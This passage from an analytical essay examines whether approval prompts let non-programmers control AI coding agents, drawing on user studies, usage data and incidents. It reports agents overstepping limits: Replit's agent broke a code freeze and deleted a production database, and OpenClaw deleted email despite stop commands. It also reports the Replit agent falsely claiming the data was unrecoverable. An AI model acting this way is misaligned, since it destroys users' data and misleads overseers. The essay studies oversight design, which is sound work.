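More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were overreach. Overreach would presumably be much rarer on a vibe-coding platform, so at the same hit and false-alarm rates, false alarms would make up a larger share of an operator's refusals.

As an illustration, suppose an agent asks about 1,000 actions, of which 10 are unwanted, and the operator answers as accurately as Yan's participants did under per-action approval:

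| | Refused | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 unwanted actions | 6 | 4 |
| 990 wanted actions | 58 | 932 |

The operator refuses 64 actions, but only about six of them are unwanted. Answering the prompts takes a little over two hours at eight seconds each.

For each unwanted action they stop, operators spend about 22 minutes answering prompts and make roughly ten mistaken refusals. This is worthwhile if the action would have done serious harm, such as deleting a customer table that has no backup, but not if it would only have changed the colour of a button. Four unwanted actions still get through, so an operator with an irreplaceable table needs a backup whether or not the prompts are on.

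The real figures could be better or worse. People who rarely see an unwanted action may stop expecting one, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that automation leaves people least prepared for such rare events. That would lower the hit rate, but it would probably also reduce mistaken refusals, because people would approve more of everything.

### How much to make of Yan's result

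On a favourable reading, the prompts worked for people with no software background. Without prompts, all 18 actions would have run, including the seven overreach actions. Per-action approval stopped about four of those seven per person and interfered with very little of the useful work, and it required no training.

The results can also be read unfavourably, because the conditions were easy. Participants saw only 18 short, plain prompts, and the instructions told them that their job was to make decisions as if supervising a new assistant. Even so, about a third let the assistant read their private messages, and about a third let it permanently delete a work file. An operator with a half-finished app and a customer waiting has more reason to click "Approve" than these participants did.

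Both readings fit the data, and the lack of real stakes makes it hard to choose between them. The bank account and the messages were imaginary, so participants had less reason to protect them than they would real ones. Participants also lost nothing by refusing. Real stakes could therefore raise or lower the refusal rate.

The study also has a single author. Participants took about 11 minutes on average, so it cannot show what happens over weeks of use. The designs it compares differed in several ways at once, including when people decided and how broad each decision was, so the rules alone may not explain the lower protection in the standing-rules group.

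Nineteen of the 35 people in that group also joined late, when Yan reopened recruitment for that design only, so they were not randomly assigned to it. The result does not seem to depend on them. Among the randomly assigned participants, standing rules blocked 25 points less overreach than per-action approval, though only 16 of those participants had set rules.

### Other experiments with the general public

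Several other experiments help to explain when people refuse. None screened out programmers as strictly as Yan did, except for one with business users.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 US adults to train a fictional assistant by deciding which personal data it could share. Every request carried a warning that the agent might collect incorrect or unnecessary data, and a quarter of the requests included data the task did not need. Participants shared this unneeded data 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed it was needed, and refused to share it 62.5% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary.

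Understanding therefore made a large difference, as supporters of informed approval would expect. But people still shared more than a third of the data they had judged unnecessary, close to the 40% of overreaching actions that Yan's participants approved when reviewing actions one at a time.

How sensitive the data sounded also seemed to matter. Participants often withheld Social Security numbers that the task needed, but shared the name of an online workspace 88.9% of the time when it was not needed. Judging by how sensitive something sounds works tolerably well for personal data, where the sensitive items have familiar names. It would help much less with a command like `sed -i`, because a non-programmer is unlikely to know that it overwrites files.

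People may find it hard to judge a whole plan before approving it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as setting alarms and paying a credit card bill. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, and three of its six plans contained flaws. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct outcome. Those who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of both the flawed plans and the sound ones, so their answers did not distinguish between the two.

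This was a harsh test because some of the flaws were technical. One plan put two currency transactions into a single step, so the agent carried out only one. People who could edit the plans sometimes improved this plan, but they also damaged correct ones.

The same participants did better when they could check the agent's work against their own wishes. In a task to plan a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was sound, but it often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. When participants approved each step, the share of correct results rose from around 5% to just over 20%. That is still low, but it suggests that people help more when they can see that the agent has chosen wrongly.

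*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for manipulative web designs, such as boxes already ticked to share data. People supervising a web agent avoided 10 of the 16 types more often than people browsing alone did, did worse on two, and did about the same on the other four. For harmful preselected options, the avoidance rate was 33% among people browsing alone and 80% among those supervising an agent.

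But the supervisors noticed fewer manipulative designs than people browsing alone. They often avoided a trick by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, which left some of the work they wanted unfinished. They also felt less in control while supervising, although they were mostly safer. In Yan's experiment, the standing-rules group felt as much in control as everyone else but was less safe, so how much control people feel they have is a poor guide to how safe they are.

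How a system divides the work may matter more than the supervisor's ability to step in. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four forms of oversight with 48 people in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*. The form of oversight affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than it affected whether they corrected those actions once they were visible. Forms that involved a plan led to fewer problematic actions, which is a reason to use plan approval even if people are poor at spotting flawed plans.

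### From everyday actions to SQL and shell commands

Yan's participants judged emails, purchases and bank records. None of these experiments tested approval prompts for SQL or shell commands on people who could not read them, so applying the result to people who approve such commands is an inference.

The closest evidence comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). The researchers recruited marketing and sales professionals with no professional programming experience, 10 for a first survey and 18 for a second. An AI model wrote and ran code to analyse a company's sales, and the participants read only a plain-language account of what it had done. The researchers had checked each account against the code. They also warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, asked them to list its shortcomings, and offered a bonus to those who did best.

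Participants found many real problems, but they never all caught the same one, and each missed some that could have led to bad business decisions. In one task, the AI had to estimate how sales would change at prices between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Half of the first group noticed. When the researchers laid out the account in clear steps, eight of nine people noticed, but when they also listed alternatives for each step, only four of nine did.

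The participants had most trouble with things the AI had left out. Although they worked in marketing, most did not notice that it had ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales. The shop owner merging two name columns faces the same kind of problem, because the danger comes from an unmentioned backup and a missing last name. Every account in these surveys contained at least one flaw, so the surveys cannot show how often such people would reject good work.

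Unwanted actions are harder for non-programmers to recognise when an agent is building software. A traveller can see that a public post has nothing to do with getting to the airport, but a shop owner who asks for a discount feature, and doesn't know how such a feature is built, cannot easily tell whether it needs a new database table.

Programmers can also struggle to spot errors in AI-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are statements in code about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) cites earlier work in which users had trouble finding errors in AI-written SQL, especially in complex queries.

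Operators who cannot read a command might approve it because it looks official or refuse it because it looks alarming. Either habit would bring the hit rate and the false-alarm rate closer together. Yan's score of 54 therefore probably overstates how well a shop owner would judge raw SQL. It is a better guide to how the owner would do when the prompt describes the action in plain language, such as deleting 1,240 customers' first names.

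## Attention to repeated prompts, and whether programmers do better

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts each and knew that this was their whole task. Someone who builds an app over several weeks with an ask-before-acting mode switched on could face hundreds, usually while thinking about something else. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to prompts as their number grows, and it comes from the amount of work involved. Habituation is a related effect in which a person responds less and less to something that keeps recurring in the same form without consequence. It can set in even when each prompt takes only a second.

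Not paying attention to a prompt is different from not understanding it. A programmer who has just approved forty harmless commands may approve `ALTER TABLE bookings DROP COLUMN phone;` without reading it, even though a glance would have revealed the deletion. A dog groomer who can't program may study the same line for five minutes and still not know that it erases every customer's phone number. A plain-language explanation would help the groomer but do little for the programmer, who isn't reading the prompt.

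A non-programmer may wrongly approve a request because they don't understand it, aren't paying attention, or both, and the approval looks the same in each case. Programmers are a useful comparison because they can understand most of what they approve, so inattention is a more likely reason for their wrong approvals.

### Browser warnings

Researchers studied this problem in web browsers long before coding agents existed. Browsers warn people when a site may contain malicious software or a connection may not be private. In 2013, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt published *Alice in Warningland*, a large field study of how people responded to real warnings. People heed some warnings much more than others, although many security specialists assumed for years that everyone clicked past them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026)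 cites the study as evidence that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

People still pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. A 2015 brain-imaging study by Bonnie Brinton Anderson and colleagues found that people's brains responded less to security warnings with repetition, but that changing the warnings' appearance reduced this effect. Hossain and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 2010 study by Rainer Böhme and Stefan Köpsell, in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate.

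Approval prompts on vibe-coding platforms are probably closer to those consent dialogs than to browser warnings. A browser shows a warning because it has detected something suspicious, so the warning is itself evidence of a problem. An approval prompt often appears just because the action is of a certain type, such as a shell command, and most actions of that type are harmless. Changing the prompt's colours or layout might restore some attention, but the operator would soon learn that the new version is usually harmless too.

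Operators who can't read code may also habituate faster than programmers, because commands look more alike to them. The difference between `ls` (list files) and `rm` (delete files) is obvious to a programmer but not to the groomer. Nobody seems to have tested whether they do habituate faster.

### What programmers say they do

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants in August and September 2026 through LinkedIn, referrals and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

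The researchers excluded most of the 583 survey responses they received. They removed 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, and another 251 because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. They then inspected 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven, including one with a written answer that began "A strong survey response would be:". This screening may have removed some honest developers who work quickly, but the main results pointed in the same direction in both recruitment groups.

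The researchers asked the developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. The types included reading passwords and other secrets, changing production settings, and running destructive commands. This table gives the share of developers who often approved at least one type this way.

| Developers | Often approved at least one type without close review |
|---|---|
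| All respondents | 64% |
| Those who carefully reviewed most or all AI-written code | 61% |
| Those who reviewed code less carefully | 67% |
| Those aware of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents | 70% |
| Those aware of none | 43% |

The gap between careful and less careful code reviewers is small and could be due to chance. Many developers who check an agent's code evidently do not check the commands it runs, even though a command can delete data without leaving any trace in the code.

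The difference by awareness is larger, and people who knew of more incidents reported more approval without close review. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it doesn't seem to arise only because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more on autopilot. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven action types. These results don't show that knowing about risks makes people careless, but they do suggest that telling operators about past incidents would be a weak safeguard.

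One habit did go with closer attention. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to wave through four types of action:

- reading secrets or other sensitive files
- accessing personal, customer or regulated data
- changing infrastructure, database or production settings
- running destructive or privileged commands

The associations were moderate at most, and careful people may simply be more likely both to review diffs and to approve carefully. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check before they approve. People who can't read diffs, like the groomer, can't adopt the one review practice that had a fairly broad link to careful approval.

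Developers who checked edge cases, meaning unusual inputs such as an empty field, were less likely to approve destructive commands without reading them. Non-programmers could do this too, since anyone can leave a field blank and see what happens, but the students whom Geng and colleagues watched on Replit hardly ever did. The link is also only one of 76 that Wu and colleagues tested. Another was that people who consulted documentation were more likely to let an agent read secrets without looking closely.

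These are all self-reports, and approving without close review can be sensible. A developer who has seen the agent run the same test fifty times risks little by not reading the fifty-first request. The 64% therefore measures how common the habit is, not how often it leads to harm.

### Skimming takes skill

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, about 70% of whom had at least six years' experience in IT. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skimmed them and 20.6% that they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people tend not to notice or admit this.

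One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another disliked having to click something every ten seconds because it defeated the point of using a faster tool. A third described reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away, then testing the result and shipping it. A shop owner who wants a discount feature working before the weekend faces the same pressures.

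In the same survey, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, far more than said they read the requests carefully. Some people apparently count something other than reading as paying attention, and their other answers suggest they mean focusing on certain requests or certain parts of a request. About three-quarters looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% looked harder at unexpected ones. Nearly a third checked which file the request named, and a quarter concentrated on the command or title.

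Skimming is a reasonable way to handle many prompts, but it depends on being able to understand them. A programmer who skims can let `ls` pass and stop at `rm`. An operator usually can't tell which commands are dangerous or which steps are unexpected, so they have no basis for choosing where to stop and gain nothing from the same quick look.

Programmers are also better protected from their mistakes. Some interviewees were less attentive because their agent ran in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach. One relied on backups and on Git, a tool that keeps earlier versions of a project's files. An operator who approves prompts as casually without those protections takes a much larger risk.

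### What the usage records show

Anthropic has better data than any survey because it can see what people do in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default, and its figures help justify that change.

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It takes the figure as a sign that many people click by reflex. But the approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because if only 1 in 100 actions were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99% of all actions.

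Users' responses to plans are more informative. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are clearly reading at least some of what the agent shows them. Plans also contain more to disagree with than a single command does, and a rejection may just mean that the user wants a change. Still, if operators behave similarly, they may pay the most attention when approving plans. That doesn't mean they reject the right ones. In the *Plan-Then-Execute* experiment, people who could not edit the plans distrusted sound and flawed ones equally often.

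Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to find out whether people notice a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The testers knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

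Attention also fell as the number of prompts increased. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Wu and colleagues had hypothesized, but not tested, that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows. These results are the most direct support for that hypothesis so far. The people who get through 50 prompts may differ from those who see fewer, so repetition may not account for the whole drop.

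The early figure matters more than the decline, because testers were already approving five out of six dangerous commands before fatigue had much time to build up. On these numbers, users would still approve most dangerous commands even if a platform eliminated fatigue.

Real users may not do this badly. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic calls them professional testers and gives no measure of their coding skill, so some may not have understood the command. But the test resembled ordinary use in one way that Yan's experiment did not, because a single bad request came in a long run of routine ones. People in Yan's per-action group saw overreach in more than a third of their prompts and refused about 60% of it. The two experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to how rare the bad request was, but the result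 is what one would expect if people stop looking for something they rarely see.

### Turning the prompts off and watching instead

Many programmers deal with fatigue by getting rid of the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Among active users of the command-line version in June 2026, 49.5% had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and 43% had a very broad one, such as a rule allowing any Python program to run. Since a Python program can do almost anything, including delete files, such a rule removes most of the protection while leaving the impression that some remains. Zhong and colleagues, whose reports of misused files often involved automatic approval, blame prompts that come too often and explain too little.

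People who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let everything run automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, a figure that rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of the agent's work after an instruction) in which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

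That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of how much danger people avert. People have more reason to interrupt an agent that no longer stops to ask. When Anthropic had its model Claude classify the reasons for interrupting, the most common was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

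Non-programmers could do some of this supervising. The groomer, for example, will notice if the agent starts building a hotel-booking page. *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of real coding-agent sessions, includes vibe-coding sessions, in which the person relies entirely on the agent to write the code. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts whatever the style of work, so people who leave all the coding to an agent still challenge what it does. Some of them could presumably read code, though, because the category reflects only who wrote it. Most of the pushback also came as corrections after the agent had finished, which is soon enough to fix a misplaced button but may not recover the data in a deleted table.

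### Would learning to code help?

Given these findings, a programming course is unlikely to make operators safe. An operator almost has to be able to read raw SQL or shell commands to judge a prompt that shows them, but many people who can read such prompts don't. A course would teach the groomer to spot `DROP COLUMN phone`, but the groomer might then pay as little attention to prompts as many programmers do.

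Researchers have not compared programmers and non-programmers on the same set of prompts, so nobody knows how much better programmers do. Programmers probably do better on raw commands, if only because they can tell which ones deserve attention. Learning to code might also teach useful habits, such as inspecting diffs. The ability to read code matters less when a prompt describes the consequences in plain language, as Yan's did. The evidence counts against relying only on that ability, but it gives no reason to think the ability is useless.

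### If a beginner sees only a few prompts

Findings about programmers may also not apply to non-programmers. Someone who uses Claude Code all day might answer more prompts in a morning than the groomer answers in a month, particularly if the groomer's platform requires few approvals by default. With so few prompts, the groomer might read each one twice and call a friend who knows about databases.

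Some evidence supports this. Anthropic's testers did better early in their sessions, and the interviewee who stopped caring had cared at first. Beginners may also trigger fewer actions that need approval. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, each instruction led to about five actions in a typical novice session and twelve in an expert one. But "expert" there means someone who knows the task well, whether or not they can program. An accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly what the script must check counts as an expert, and a groomer who knows the booking business thoroughly might too.

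Experiments with few prompts are less encouraging. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to each decide whether to approve 12 requests, after two for practice. Half of the requests were unsafe, meaning they broke a restriction the user had set. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, which gave only a short description of the action, approved 55% of the unsafe requests and 92% of the safe ones. Twelve decisions are too few to cause much fatigue. In Yan's experiment, people who saw 10 prompts refused no more of the overreach than people who saw 18, although the two designs also differed in other ways.

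Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that those volunteers lacked information more than the willingness to read it. Another group made the same number of decisions but also saw the exact details of the action, the user's original restriction and a log of what the agent had done so far. They approved 32.5% of the unsafe requests. Their median decision took 39 seconds, compared with 16 for the first group, so they did read the extra information, at least for twelve decisions.

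None of these experiments reproduces the groomer's situation, in which a real prompt about real customers appears once every week or two. Attention may well be better there than in a session with 50 prompts, but it can only help if the groomer can understand the prompt.

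## Whether the operator's answer controls what happens

Even a groomer who reads every prompt, understands it and refuses exactly the right ones has control only if a refusal stops the action and the harm depends on a step the groomer is asked to approve.

An operator's "no" reliably stops a command only if software enforces it. A coding agent combines a language model, which writes commands, with ordinary software, which runs them. With a real approval prompt, that software holds the command back until someone clicks "Approve". If the operator instead types "ask me before you change anything", that instruction is just part of the conversation the model processes. The model usually follows it, but nothing holds the command back if it doesn't. The operator may not notice the difference for weeks, because the agent stops and asks in both cases.

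### Meaningful human control

Lawyers and philosophers have debated a similar problem with autonomous weapons. Many governments want people to keep "meaningful human control" over attacks, but for years nobody said exactly what that required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a definition and also applied it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

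They argue that being "in the loop" does not automatically put a person in control. The person may influence only the parts of the process that matter least, or may know too little to choose well. In an extreme case, the person presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. An operator answering the fiftieth approval prompt of the day may be doing little more than that.

Their definition has two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. The test is what the system would have done if either had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so its answers were right as long as the wolves stood in snow. An agent that leaves a database alone during a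 ban on changes may likewise have had no occasion to touch it, so its good behaviour is weak evidence that the ban works.

The prompt about merging two name columns can fail this test even if clicking "Deny" leaves the columns as they were. The shop owner wants no customer to disappear from the records. But an owner who doesn't know about the missing last names would click "Approve" whether 35 customers were about to lose their names or none were, so the outcome doesn't depend on what the owner cares about.

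Tracing requires at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it might have, and to realise that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this can fail in an army. The programmers know the weapon's limits but assume its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A vibe-coding platform could easily have the same gap, with engineers who know how the agent fails but leave the decision to a shop owner who makes it without that knowledge.

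The person who understands doesn't have to be at the controls or act at the last moment. A designer can also shape the surroundings so that the hard cases never come up. For a self-driving car that can't drive safely around cyclists, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes. Similarly, a platform can keep its agent away from live data without asking the operator anything.

The theory leaves open whose reasons count in a given case, and its creators acknowledge that people will disagree about this. The question matters a lot on these platforms, because the groomer's customers have an interest in who can read their phone numbers but never see a prompt.

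### The Replit database

The best-known failure of control on a vibe-coding platform happened in July 2025, after Jason Lemkin had spent nine days building an app with Replit's agent. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. Fortune first calls him a software engineer but later describes him as a tech entrepreneur, and SaaStr presents the project as a test of vibe coding "without a developer". He knew the software business far better than a groomer would, but he was working in much the same way.

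Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, standing instructions in a project file also required the agent to get explicit permission before making changes and to show every proposed change first. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

The agent then ran this command without asking:

```
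npm run db:push
```

`npm run` starts a shortcut saved in the project. A shortcut called `db:push` usually changes the database's structure to match the app's code, which can mean deleting tables and everything in them. The production database lost its records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

When Lemkin demanded an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" because the database appeared to be empty. This is weak evidence of what went wrong, since a model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour without any record of the cause. The agent also falsely told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the database to an earlier state, was impossible and that no backups existed. Lemkin restored the data from a backup. The app was only a demonstration, according to heise online, but the deleted data was real, and Lemkin estimated the loss at about 100 hours of work.

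The false statement that the data was gone for good also threatened Lemkin's control, because an operator who believes it may stop looking for the data or build over what is left. Lemkin told Fortune that he now understands better how these systems behave and would challenge such a claim.

Replit's software did not hold the command back for approval. The freeze existed only as text the model was supposed to obey, and SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on Replit as it then worked. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, found a similar problem when it analysed Replit's agent and several others. It concluded that the agents treat a user's requirements as preferences, and it wants separate software to extract the rules and enforce them.

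A binding prompt would probably have saved the database, even if it had shown only the raw command. Nothing in `npm run db:push` suggests deletion, and Lemkin might well have approved it on an ordinary day. But during a freeze the right answer to every request is "no", and an operator can give that answer without knowing anything about databases.

Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had announced several changes. He wrote that such a deletion "should never be possible". At the time, Replit used one database for previews, tests and the live app, which SaaStr had not realised. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, so that the agent's experiments could no longer reach live data. It also improved rollback, gave the agent access to Replit's documentation on recovery, and started work on a planning-only mode in which people could talk to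 the agent without risk to the project.

Of these, only the planning mode makes the operator's "no" more effective, and only while the operator stays in that mode. SaaStr doubted that it would amount to a real freeze. Separating the databases protects someone like Lemkin more, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction and the operator doesn't notice.

### An expert, a photographer and a developer

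Even people with more training than Lemkin may lose control. Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where her job is to get AI systems to do what people intend. Fortune (2026) reports that a mishap in February made her the most talked-about person at the company.

Yue was using OpenClaw, an AI agent that ran on her home computer and took instructions through a chat app. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. After she connected her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails, more than 200 according to TechBriefly (2026).

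Yue's explanation, which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced, is that the real inbox was too big. When a conversation grows too long for a model to handle, the agent's software replaces older parts with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Compaction removed Yue's instruction to wait. The agent had followed that instruction for weeks with the test inbox only because the conversation was short.

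She noticed the problem almost at once but couldn't stop the agent by messaging it. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked it what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then told it twice to stop, the second time in capital letters. The agent kept running commands, and she had to run to the computer to end it. Her expertise may have helped her see what was happening, but her messages went to the same model that had already lost her first instruction.

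The operator in a third case did lack training. In November 2025, a Greek photographer and graphic designer, identified only as Tassos M, was using Google's coding agent Antigravity to build a program that would sort photos by rating. He told the news site The Register that he was not a developer and knew only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript, the languages of web pages. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes how the agent, while clearing the project's temporary files, wiped his whole D drive. AI Incident Database's *Antigravity IDE* entry records the command:

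```
rmdir /s /q d:\
```

The `rmdir` command removes a folder, and `/s` makes it delete everything inside as well. The agent should have named one folder on the drive, but it gave `d:\`, which is the entire drive. The `/q` option, short for "quiet", turned off Windows' own confirmation prompt, the last one the owner would have seen before the deletion.

Antigravity had not asked Tassos M for approval, because he was using its Turbo mode, in which the agent runs commands without asking. He could not recover most of what the agent had deleted, but he had copies of most of it on another drive. Another user has since reported in *CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, that Antigravity erased a whole C drive on 21 July 2026.

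The largest of the four deletions happened to a developer. In September 2026, the man, whom the agent addressed as Craig, was using Claude Code on software that analyses past prices of stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had told the agent to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten such jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test area that contained 614 Windows folders that looked ordinary but pointed to his real files elsewhere on the computer.

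While clearing out the test area, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files. Some 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 were live. The deletion took 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. It also destroyed the contents of the developer's Git history, which could normally have been used to recover the files.

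Unlike the agents in the other cases, this one seems to have been trying to follow its instructions, but it was wrong about which files were copies. As soon as it had finished, it told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. More obedient models would prevent another Replit case, but not necessarily a mistake like this one.

### What a pause could have prevented

These losses are the best argument for approval prompts. TechRadar's *Google’s Antigravity AI deleted a developer’s drive and then apologized* treats the photographer's loss as a warning about tools that act without asking people first. SaaStr, after its own experience, wants destructive actions to require human approval. Anyone who owns a computer can understand "Delete everything on drive D", including a groomer who may not understand `rmdir /s /q d:\`.

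The table gives my estimate of what would have happened if the agent's software had held each deletion back and asked.

| Case | Prompt showing only the raw command | Prompt stating the consequences | What limited the actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably refused, because of the freeze | Almost certainly refused | A backup |
| OpenClaw | Probably refused, because Yue expected to approve each deletion | Almost certainly refused | Yue reaching the computer |
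| Antigravity | Uncertain; the only clue is that the path stops at `d:\` | Almost certainly refused | Copies on another drive |
| Claude Code | Probably approved, because clearing the test area was part of the job | Refused, if the prompt counted the live files | Not the Git history, which went too |

The entry for Claude Code shows that a prompt's usefulness depends heavily on where its information comes from. An agent that mistook the pointers for ordinary folders would have described the action as clearing out a test area, and the developer would have had every reason to approve it. Ordinary software could have followed the pointers first and reported that 48,218 of the files were outside the test area, which would have given even a non-programmer enough information to refuse.

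In the experiments described earlier, about a third of Yan's participants let an assistant permanently delete a work file, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command. These results are a reason for caution, but the file was a single old timesheet rather than a whole drive, and the testers saw the dangerous command among dozens of routine ones. If a platform asked only about mass deletions that it could not reverse, most operators would see such a prompt a few times a year, and it would look different from everything else on their screen.

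The pause also has to come before the action starts. The Claude Code agent deleted about 470 live files a second. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* argues more generally that adding a person guarantees little when the system works at a speed and scale far beyond human abilities. Yue had several minutes and knew exactly what she wanted to stop, but that wasn't enough either.

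Four publicised cases can't show how often prompts would help. All four accounts began as the operator's own social media posts, one of them since deleted, so they over-represent spectacular losses, as do the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. They also under-represent successful prompts, because a prompt that stops a deletion doesn't make the news.

### The access rule nobody wrote

In all four cases the agent did something, so there was at least a moment at which software could have asked. Other harm comes from something the agent left out. Suppose the groomer asks for online booking, and the agent proposes this migration:

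```sql
CREATE TABLE bookings (
  customer_id uuid,
  dog_name text,
  phone text
);
```

It creates a table with a column for the customer's ID, one for the dog's name and one for the phone number. Every line does what it should. The trouble is that the migration ends too early. It also needed something like this:

```sql
ALTER TABLE bookings ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY "own bookings" ON bookings
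  FOR SELECT USING (auth.uid() = customer_id);
```

Row-level security makes the database check each row before returning it. The policy lets a logged-in customer read only rows with their ID. Without these lines, the database may return the whole table to anyone who requests it.

This matters on Lovable because visitors' browsers commonly send requests straight to an app's database, which a company called Supabase often runs. The groomer's booking page might request only one customer's appointments, but a stranger can change the request to cover everybody's. Alex Stamos, a security executive interviewed in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025), recommends that the app itself fetch the data and pass on only what each person may see. Albergotti likens this to delivering people's mail instead of letting them wander around the post office. Stamos thought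 that a direct connection could be made safe but that the odds of getting it right were "extremely low".

The first broad measurement came from Matt Palmer, who works at Replit, a competitor of Lovable. *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer edited one request to a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into web pages, and obtained the email addresses of about 500 users. Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that visited the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase and tried the same method on each. It worked on 303 data sources in 170 projects, or about 10% of the projects. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services.

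Palmer had a commercial reason to look for faults in Lovable, and projects in a showcase are not a random sample. But the script checked only home pages and never logged in, so it could have missed exposures elsewhere in the apps. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the weakness as critical in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), at 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and notes that Lovable disputes the entry.

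In April 2025, Lovable added a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether it worked. A month later, Palmer went back to the LinkedIn site, which a Lovable employee maintained. The site now had a rule for logged-in users, but Palmer got past it by removing the login details from a request. He could read the data and add a record marked as paid. An operator who had seen a clean scan would have had no reason to suspect the flaw.

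Measurements from 2026 suggest that exposed data is still common. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field and the newspaper Handelsblatt found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive.

| Lovable projects, December 2025 to September 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found in the archive | 159,041 |
| Stored data with Supabase | 34,545 |
| Sent database entries to a visitor who had not logged in | 24,664 |
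| Sent entries that included email addresses | 7,403 |

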